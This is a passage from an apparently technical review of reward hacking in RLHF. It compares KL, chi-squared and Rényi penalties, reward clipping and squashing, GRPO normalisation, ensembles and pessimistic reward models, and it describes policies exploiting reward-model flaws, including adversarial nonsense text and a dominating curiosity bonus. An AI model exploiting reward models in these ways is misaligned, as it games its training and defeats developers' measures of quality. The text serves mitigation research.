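| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

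In the top row, a standard setting for DPO, the difference between DPO and χPO is within the noise. DPO deteriorates quickly with longer training or a smaller $\beta$. χPO deteriorates much less, although it also declines after four passes at the larger $\beta$.

At the same $\beta$, however, χPO has a stronger penalty than DPO because it adds a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty. Its policies stayed much closer to the base policy. The comparison includes no DPO run with $\beta$ above 0.05, so it doesn't show whether DPO would still lose with a stronger penalty. It does show that χPO is far less sensitive to a badly chosen $\beta$, which is an advantage for a developer who can't see the gold reward.

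### Rényi budgets and what they leave open

Zhang and colleagues work out the best policy when the Rényi divergence may not exceed a fixed budget. Unless the budget is large enough for the policy to give only top-scoring answers, the optimal ratio is

$$\rho(y) \;\propto\; \big(U(x,y) - t\big)_+^{1/(\alpha - 1)}$$

where the subscript means that negative values count as zero, and the threshold $t$ is whatever uses up the budget. Answers below $t$ disappear, and the weight of the others grows as a power of their excess over $t$. If one answer exceeds the threshold by 10 points and another by 1,000, order 2 favours the second by a factor of 100 and order 4 by a factor of 4.6. Exponential tilting with $\beta = 100$ favours it by about 20,000.

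As $\alpha$ goes to infinity, the power goes to zero and every answer above $t$ gets the same weight. A Rényi budget of very high order therefore amounts to keeping the top-scoring fraction of answers.

Their Theorem 5.2 limits the proxy gain when the centred reward is sub-Weibull with parameter $\theta$ and has scale $C$:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[U] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[U] \;\le\; C\Big(2^{1/\theta}\big[D_\alpha(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) + C_{\alpha,\theta}\big]^{1/\theta} + 2\Big)$$

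The constant $C_{\alpha,\theta}$ depends only on the order and the tail, so a fixed Rényi budget rules out the unlimited proxy gains that a fixed KL budget allows. The bound is again very loose. For $\theta = ½$ and order 2, it is about $335\,C$ when the two policies are identical and about $410\,C$ at 1 nat. In the same two cases, the Cauchy-Schwarz bound gives 0 and 1.3 standard deviations. The new bound grows as a power of the divergence, while the Cauchy-Schwarz bound grows exponentially. If $C$ is about one standard deviation, the new bound is tighter only above roughly 15 nats.

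Neither bound guarantees any gold reward. Suppose quality is Gaussian with standard deviation 1, and the error is independent and follows the power law $x^{-3}$. The table gives calculated results for the policy with the highest proxy reward at each budget.

| Chi-squared budget | Rényi budget, order 2 | Proxy gain | Gold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.1 nats | 1.8 | 0.86 |
| 8.4 | 2.2 nats | 3.1 | 1.09 |
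| 43 | 3.8 nats | 5.7 | 1.00 |
| 3,800 | 8.2 nats | 28 | 0.21 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 nats | 190 | 0.03 |

The proxy gain stays finite at every budget, as the theory requires, but gold reward rises and then falls almost all the way back, so the budget still has to be chosen well. The same is true at infinite order, because keeping only the top-scoring answers returns average quality to the base level when errors are heavy-tailed and independent.

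A Rényi penalty is also weaker than a Rényi budget, and Zhang and colleagues use the penalty in their experiments. In the first table, one policy always scores above 10,000. The ratio of its probability to the base model's is the same for every answer it gives, so its Rényi divergence is 27.6 nats at every order, the same as its KL divergence. Subtracting $\beta D_\alpha$ with $\beta = 1$ therefore leaves an improvement of about 14,970 points, as it does with KL.

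The same holds for any heavy-tailed reward. A policy that always answers above a threshold $t$ earns a reward of at least $t$ and incurs a penalty of $\beta \log(1/\bar F(t))$. Under a heavy tail, $t$ can exceed that penalty by any amount, so the Rényi-penalised objective is unbounded for every $\beta$ and every order. This happens because the definition of Rényi divergence includes a logarithm. With a plain chi-squared penalty, the same policy would incur about $10^{12}\beta$ when $\bar F(t) = 10^{-12}$. The Rényi penalty is therefore large for a policy that only rarely departs from the base model to collect extreme rewards, but for a policy that always answers above the threshold, it is the same as the KL penalty.

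### Training runs with a Rényi penalty

Gold reward collapsed under a KL penalty in the training experiment that raised proxy scores to the power 6, 8 or 10 to make rewards heavy-tailed. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the runs with Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, gold reward was much more stable, typically rising and then levelling off. Proxy and gold reward kept rising together over the range that the policies covered.

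They interpret this as evidence that Rényi penalties suit heavy-tailed rewards. The runs don't isolate that effect, because $\beta$ was 1 for every order. A Rényi divergence is at least as large as the KL divergence for the same policy, so every Rényi run had a penalty at least as strong as the KL penalty, and possibly far stronger. A KL penalty with a larger $\beta$ might also have kept the policy out of the region where gold reward collapsed. Gao and colleagues found that a stronger KL penalty acted much like early stopping, which would also produce a curve that levels off. A fair test would tune $\beta$ separately for each divergence and compare the best gold rewards.

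A second problem is that the power transformation also changes the scale of the scores, possibly by a lot. The researchers standardised the proxy scores before the transformation and report no rescaling afterwards. If the original scores were Gaussian with standard deviation 1, the transformed ones would have a standard deviation of about 100 for power 6, 1,400 for power 8 and 26,000 for power 10, which is like dividing $\beta$ by the same factors. The experiment lacks a control run that multiplies the original scores by 1,400 to match power 8.

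The training algorithm may have removed some of this difference. Standard GRPO divides the rewards for each prompt by their standard deviation within the group, which cancels any change of scale but also shrinks outliers. With four answers per prompt, as here, no answer can score more than about 1.7 standard deviations above its group's average, however extreme its original reward. If the runs used this normalisation, the heavy tail had little effect on the policy.

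As a check on the transformation, Zhang and colleagues also made rewards heavy-tailed by adding mean-zero Weibull noise. Gold reward again rose and levelled off with Rényi penalties of orders 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. They report no KL run with this noise, so the check doesn't show whether a KL penalty would have failed.

The divergence is also hard to measure. They estimated it from 16 prompts at each evaluation. With one answer per prompt, a policy that exploits the reward model once in 1,000 answers would have less than a 2% chance of doing so in the sample. Rényi divergences depend more heavily than KL on these rare answers with large probability ratios, so the estimates are least reliable for the answers that matter most to the theory.

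### Training runs under attack

The other experiment uses TOMPA, a search for nonsense text that a reward model scores highly, with the Skywork model as the target and no artificial stretching of scores. Zhang and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy on 5,000 prompts, with eight answers per prompt and $\beta = 1$, and compared KL with Rényi penalties of orders 2 and 4. An older OpenAssistant reward model supplied the gold score.

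With the KL penalty, the target score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell. With both Rényi penalties, the two scores tended to rise together, and the gold score levelled off. The target scores also had a lighter upper tail than with KL, especially at order 4.

This is better evidence than the stretched scores, because the high rewards came from real flaws in a widely used reward model. But the equal values of $\beta$ remain a problem, and the gold score is a weak measure of quality here. The attack passes the policy's token IDs directly to the Skywork model, which decodes them with its own vocabulary, so the scored text can differ from what the policy wrote. The OpenAssistant model then rates that text without being given the prompt. A higher gold score therefore means that the text looks more like a good answer to some question, but it can't show that the policy answered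 the question it was given.

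## Changing the reward instead of the penalty

A developer can also keep the KL penalty and change the reward. Some training methods reduce extreme scores before they affect the policy, though not all of them were designed to.

### Clipping and squashing

A bounded reward can't be heavy-tailed. If every score lies between 0 and 1, a policy that exploits the reward model in one answer out of 1,000 raises its average reward by at most 0.001. This rules out the policies that Kwa and colleagues construct, which get huge rewards with almost no KL divergence.

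Bounding the reward does not move a good answer above a bad one that the reward model scores higher. Clipping gives every answer above a limit the same score, and squashing with a smooth increasing function keeps all answers in their original order.

The effect of clipping depends heavily on the limit. As the KL penalty weakens, the optimal policy for a clipped reward approaches the base policy restricted to answers that reach the limit. In the earlier example with Gaussian quality and independent power-law error, clipping at a score that 10% of answers reach keeps the gold gain at 1.28 standard deviations, however strong the optimisation. Clipping at a score that one answer in a million reaches lets the gain shrink to 0.03. In the example where only answers with quality between -2 and -1 have noisy scores, clipping at 2 points leaves average quality at 1.57, while clipping at 4 points leaves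 it at -0.97, below the base policy's 0. A developer therefore needs some information about gold reward to choose a good limit.

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, propose a squashed reward called Preference as Reward. It compares each answer with a reference answer $y_{\text{ref}}$ from the model before reinforcement learning:

$$\sigma\big(U(x,y) - U(x,y_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

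Under the Bradley-Terry model, the sigmoid of the score gap between the new answer and the reference is the probability that a person prefers the new answer. The sigmoid compresses large gaps, which preference data barely constrain.

Suppose a good answer scores 5 points above the reference and an exploit scores 50 points above it. With the penalty weight $\beta = 0.005$ that Fu and colleagues used, exponential tilting on the raw scores multiplies the exploit's odds relative to the good answer by $e^{9000}$. After squashing, the two rewards are 0.993 and 1.000, and the factor falls to 3.8. But the exploit's reward is still half a point above that of an ordinary answer that ties with the reference, which gives a factor of about $10^{43}$. A reward between 0 and 1 therefore still allows the exact optimum to move very far from the base policy when $\beta$ is this small.

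Fu and colleagues compared several kinds of reward by using each to train Gemma2-2B, a small open model, with PPO for one pass through the data. The table gives each trained model's win rate against the starting model, judged by DeepSeek-V3 and corrected for length, and its score out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation.

| Reward | Win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 50.0% | 4.56 |
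| Raw score | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of the running mean | 0.0% | 1.26 |
| Log of the sigmoid | 47.6% | 4.82 |
| Score from five reward models with averaged weights | 60.7% | 4.73 |
| Rescaled by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| Sigmoid (Preference as Reward) | 70.8% | 5.06 |

The clipped reward failed completely even though it was bounded at every step, probably because its limits followed the policy's own recent scores. When exploits raised the running mean, the ceiling rose too. In a separate test, a fixed ceiling on the reward improved the win rate. The sigmoid also needs a fixed anchor. It worked much worse without the reference answer, though one reference per prompt was enough.

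Part of the benefit may come from a stronger penalty. Dividing every score by a range of 20 points has the same effect on the optimum as multiplying $\beta$ by 20. The sigmoid's slope never exceeds ¼, so applying it is like multiplying $\beta$ by at least 4. Fu and colleagues found that raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 also improved the win rate with the raw score. The comparison in the table doesn't tune $\beta$ for each reward, a weakness it shares with the experiments on Rényi penalties.

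Their own explanation is that very large rewards destabilize the critic, a second network that PPO trains to predict future reward, and that the critic's errors spread to the policy. They prove that bounded rewards limit the variance the critic faces, but at their discount factor of 0.999 the limit is a million, so their argument depends on the experiments. On a second dataset, PPO with raw scores collapsed for Gemma2-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, while the sigmoid kept both stable. Qwen3-4B-Base did not collapse with raw scores, and the sigmoid made little difference.

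The effect was smaller under GRPO, which has no critic. With Llama 3.1 8B, the win rate fell from about 68% to 52% on raw scores and ended near 62% with the sigmoid. With Qwen3-4B-Base, raw scores did slightly better, at 84% against 81% for the sigmoid. Fu and colleagues also report little improvement in the best checkpoint of a run, so squashing mostly stops a good policy from getting worse.

### When the extreme values are real

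Kwa and colleagues object that clipping can create a new error when true value is heavy-tailed. In their example, a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards has no incentive to make a huge gain larger or a huge loss smaller.

For example, suppose one strategy earns \$1 every day, and another earns \$2 on 99 days out of 100 and loses \$1,000 on the other. The second loses about \$8 a day on average. If the developer clips daily rewards to between -\$2 and \$2, the second strategy appears to earn \$1.96 a day, and training will steer the agent toward it. Clipping only the gains would avoid this mistake, but the agent would still ignore rare opportunities that account for much of the profit.

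Taking the logarithm of the reward is a gentler transformation that keeps more of this information, so a profit of \$1,000,000 still counts for more than one of \$1,000. If the reward has a power-law tail $x^{-3}$, its logarithm is exponential with mean ⅓, and the penalised problem has a solution whenever $\beta$ exceeds ⅓. But the agent now maximises average log profit, and the strategy that does this may not be the one that maximises average profit.

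Kwa and colleagues accept that transforming the reward can be harmless when the original reward wasn't the real goal. They point to Atari games, where researchers routinely clip changes in score to between -1 and 1. Reward models for chat seem closer to this case, since human comparisons give little evidence that one answer is 1,000 points better than another. But when the reward measures profits or lives saved, the size of the extreme values is much of what matters.

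### What group normalisation does to an outlier

GRPO limits outliers even when the developer leaves the reward alone. For each prompt the policy writes a group of $G$ answers with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and the update uses their standardised values, called advantages:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose one reward exceeds the group mean by $a$. The other deviations must add up to $-a$, so their squares add up to at least $a^2/(G-1)$. The variance is therefore at least

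$$\frac{1}{G}\left(a^2 + \frac{a^2}{G-1}\right) = \frac{a^2}{G-1}$$

and the advantage is at most $\sqrt{G-1}$, or 2.65 for a group of 8. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same value for one correct answer among wrong ones. Some software divides by $G-1$ instead of $G$ when it computes the variance, which lowers the maximum to $(G-1)/\sqrt{G}$, or 2.47, the figure in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026).

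The table shows what happens when seven answers score -1.5, -1, -0.5, 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5 and the eighth scores higher.

| Eighth score | Its advantage, dividing by 8 | Its advantage, dividing by 7 | Gap between best and worst of the other seven (dividing by 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.93 | 1.80 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 2.55 | 2.38 | 0.87 |
| 10,000 | 2.65 | 2.47 | 0.0009 |

Raising the outlier's score from 10 to 10,000 barely changes its own advantage but almost erases the differences between the other answers' advantages, so the policy learns almost nothing from that group about which ordinary answers are better. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) prove both effects in *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation*. They also measured the second on saved reward-model scores in groups of 16. When they shifted one score per group by 16 standard deviations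 of the whole score distribution, the typical difference between the other answers fell to 3.6% of its original size.

Li and colleagues propose squashing each reward's distance from a robust centre before standardising, which kept 52% of the contrast in the same test. Replacing only the mean with a robust centre kept 3.5%, because the outlier still inflated the standard deviation. In training on mathematics problems with Qwen3-4B-Base, the reward changes alone raised average accuracy by 1.0 percentage point. The full method, which also changes how training weights whole answers, raised it by 4.0 points, so most of that gain doesn't come from the reward changes. They injected no outliers into the training runs.

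Standardising also enlarges tiny differences. If seven answers have equal scores and the eighth scores 0.001 higher, its advantage is again 2.47 or 2.65. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the noise in GRPO's updates grows as the spread of rewards for a prompt shrinks. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), training with a Bradley-Terry style reward gave better and more varied answers without the division by the standard deviation. But that division also caps the outlier's advantage. Without it, an answer that scores 10,000 has an advantage of 8,750. *GOPO* (2026) instead uses ranks, which keep advantages between -2 and 2 but ignore the size of the gaps between scores.

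*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) gives an example of a small reward becoming dominant. Language-model agents doing simulated household tasks earned a bonus for improving their predictions of what they would observe next. The bonus could change an episode's total reward by at most 0.1, against 10 for finishing the task. But when every attempt in a group failed, the bonus supplied most of the variation in reward, and dividing by the standard deviation cancelled its small coefficient. Task success ended at 1% or less whether the coefficient was 0.1, 0.03 or 0.01. Removing only the division by the standard deviation restored performance to the level of training without the bonus.

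The cap of about 2.5 applies only to small groups. Wang's software standardised up to 200 individual steps together, which raises the maximum advantage to about 14.

### Why theorems about average reward may not apply

With group normalisation, a lone exploit in a group of 8 has an advantage of at most 2.65, whether it earns 10 extra points or 10,000. The policy therefore no longer benefits from making exploits rarer and more extreme, which is how the construction of Kwa and colleagues reaches unlimited reward at vanishing KL divergence.

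*What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) shows that GRPO, unlike ordinary KL-penalised training, also doesn't settle on an exponential tilting of the base policy. For groups of two, the advantages are always 1 and -1, so only the order of the two rewards matters. Near the solution, the penalty behaves like $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)$, with the two policies swapped. This divergence averages over the base policy's answers, so it hardly depends on how rare an exploit was under that policy.

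Suppose a fraction $f$ of the policy's answers are exploits, the rest are ordinary, and exploits always score higher. In groups of two, an exploit's average advantage is $1 - f$, and setting the gradient of the objective to zero gives

$$\frac{q}{f} = 1 - \frac{1-f}{\beta}$$

where $q$ is the exploit's probability under the base policy. With $\beta = 0.04$, which Vojnovic and Yun give as the default in a popular training library, $f$ is about 96% for any small $q$ above zero. If the base policy produces the exploit once in $10^{12}$ answers, this policy has an ordinary KL divergence of about 26 nats, but only 3.2 nats with the policies swapped.

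Under exponential tilting with the same $\beta$ and $q$, an exploit worth 1 extra point would make up only 7% of answers, while one worth 2 extra points would make up nearly all of them. Under GRPO, either exploit would make up 96% of answers. Group normalisation thus removes the added danger of enormous scores, but an exploit with a small advantage can still come to make up most answers if the policy ever samples it. The analysis ignores clipping of the policy update and assumes that the probability of each answer can be adjusted freely, so it describes where GRPO would settle but not how long that would take.

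### Ensembles

A developer can train several reward models and combine their scores by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a multiple of the spread. If the models make different mistakes, combining their scores can limit the effect of individual errors. The table shows how each method would score an ordinary answer when some of five models overrate it by 1,000 points.

| Combined score | One model overrates it | All five overrate it |
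|---|---|---|
| Mean | +200 | +1,000 |
| Minimum | 0 | +1,000 |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | -200 | +1,000 |

None of these rules helps with a mistake that all the models share. The models usually learn from the same comparisons, so if the dataset contains no example of a flaw, nothing corrects it in any of them. Fu and colleagues summarise the two best-known studies of reward-model ensembles, Coste et al. (2024) and Eisenstein et al. (2024), as showing that ensembles reduce overoptimisation, though correlated errors can persist.

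Even with fully independent errors, an ensemble doesn't make a heavy tail light. If each model's error has the tail $x^{-3}$, the mean of five has a tail of about $x^{-3}/25$, so extreme errors are 25 times rarer but the exponent is the same. The minimum has the tail $x^{-15}$, which is far thinner but still heavier than any exponential. In practice the minimum would be a large improvement, because an error above 10 points would occur once in $10^{15}$ answers instead of once in 1,000. But taking the minimum also lowers the scores of good answers of an unfamiliar kind, because the models disagree about those too.

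The more recent evidence comes from a comparison by Fu and colleagues, which included a reward model made by averaging the weights of five models. The averaged model takes no more compute to run than a single one. It prevented the collapse in the first pass through the data, but the win rate declined during the second pass, while the sigmoid's win rate remained stable.

### Training a reward model to be pessimistic

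Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, use a single reward model and lower its scores where the preference data don't support them. They first train it in the usual way, then fine-tune it to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_n}[U] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[U] + \lambda L(U)$$

Here $\pi_n$ is best-of-$n$ using the current reward model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference policy, and $L$ is the ordinary loss on the comparisons. Each training step samples 64 answers and lowers the highest score among them. If that score was high because annotators prefer such answers, lowering it increases $L$, so minimizing $L$ raises it again. This correction doesn't happen for an overrated answer unlike anything in the dataset.

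The method was tested on the Reddit summarisation task with 1-billion-parameter Pythia models. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model judged their summaries against human-written ones.

| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | no | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | no | 40.8% | 114.0 |

The pessimistic reward model made training without a KL penalty safe in this experiment, even though the resulting policy was very far from the reference policy. A large KL divergence therefore doesn't necessarily mean bad answers. But the best result was only 0.6 points above the ordinary reward model with a KL penalty. The second task was writing positive film reviews, for which the researchers could measure the true reward. The pessimistic method reached 98.3%, compared with 95.0% for DPO and 91.8%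 for PPO with a KL penalty.

The best-of-$n$ win rate at $n = 64$ also improved, from 32.0% to 39.2%. With the ordinary reward model, the win rate was still rising with $n$, so this gain came from choosing better among ordinary samples, not from preventing a decline.

The guarantee that Xu and colleagues prove doesn't cover heavy-tailed rewards, because it assumes that all rewards lie between $-R$ and $R$. It also assumes that the class of reward models includes the true reward and that the dataset covers the policy used for comparison. Like the guarantee for χPO, it contains a constant that grows like $e^{2R}$. It applies to best-of-$n$ policies, which for $n = 64$ are about 3.2 nats from the base policy, but not to a PPO policy at 114 nats. An exploit that appears once in a million base-policy answers will rarely be among the 64 samples, so fine-tuning has little chance to lower the exploit's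 score directly.

### Stopping at the right time

Stopping training at the peak of gold reward would avoid the decline, but finding the peak takes many judgements. A developer needs about 1,400 judgements at each of two checkpoints to detect a fall in the win rate from 70% to 65% four times out of five, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Fu and colleagues had two people rate 200 answers, which gives a standard error of about 3 percentage points. The raters agreed 78% of the time.

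Fu and colleagues suggest using the squashed reward to decide when to stop training. It levels off once the new answers are almost certain to beat the reference, according to the reward model, and in their main experiment the win rate was still high at that point. The win rate also stayed high for longer, so the exact stopping time mattered less.

However, the reward model's predicted win rates matched the judge's only up to about 80%, which corresponds to a score gap of 1.4 points. The sigmoid still has almost two thirds of its maximum slope there, so the squashed reward keeps increasing with the score well into the unreliable range. In the GRPO run with Llama 3.1 8B, the squashed reward kept rising while the win rate fell, so waiting for the reward to plateau would have meant stopping too late.

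Training data can also provide a warning signal. Wang tested a rule based on how much a reward varies within each group. The rule flagged all three held-out collapses 13 to 73 steps in advance, with at most one false alarm in 11 healthy runs. Three collapses are too few to show how reliable the rule is, and it addresses the amplification of small rewards, not heavy tails.

### Fresh labels on the policy's own answers

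New labels can correct the reward model where the policy is exploiting it. If training has raised an exploit's share from one answer in 10 million to 5%, 500 new comparisons between the current policy's answers will contain about 50 examples of the exploit among their 1,000 answers. The Bradley-Terry loss also corrects such mistakes strongly, because when an answer the reward model scores 1,000 points too high loses a comparison, the loss is about 1,000 and its gradient is close to the maximum.

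The best direct evidence is still the finding that repeated retraining delays overoptimisation, though each round helps less than the one before. Xu and colleagues mention collecting preferences during training as a more expensive alternative to a fixed dataset, but they didn't test it.

Fresh labels only help if annotators recognise the exploit. Fu and colleagues cite evidence that RLHF can make incorrect answers more convincing, and annotators who believe those answers would confirm the reward model's mistake. The survey by Wang and colleagues warns of a similar problem over many rounds, in which the policy and its evaluator adapt to each other and preserve their shared blind spots.

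Random sampling is also a poor way to find the rare, extreme exploits that heavy tails make worthwhile. If an exploit appears in 0.1% of the policy's answers, a random sample of 500 comparisons (1,000 answers) has a 37% chance of containing no example. A developer can find such exploits much more easily by sending the answers with the highest raw scores to annotators. This requires recording the scores before any clipping or squashing.
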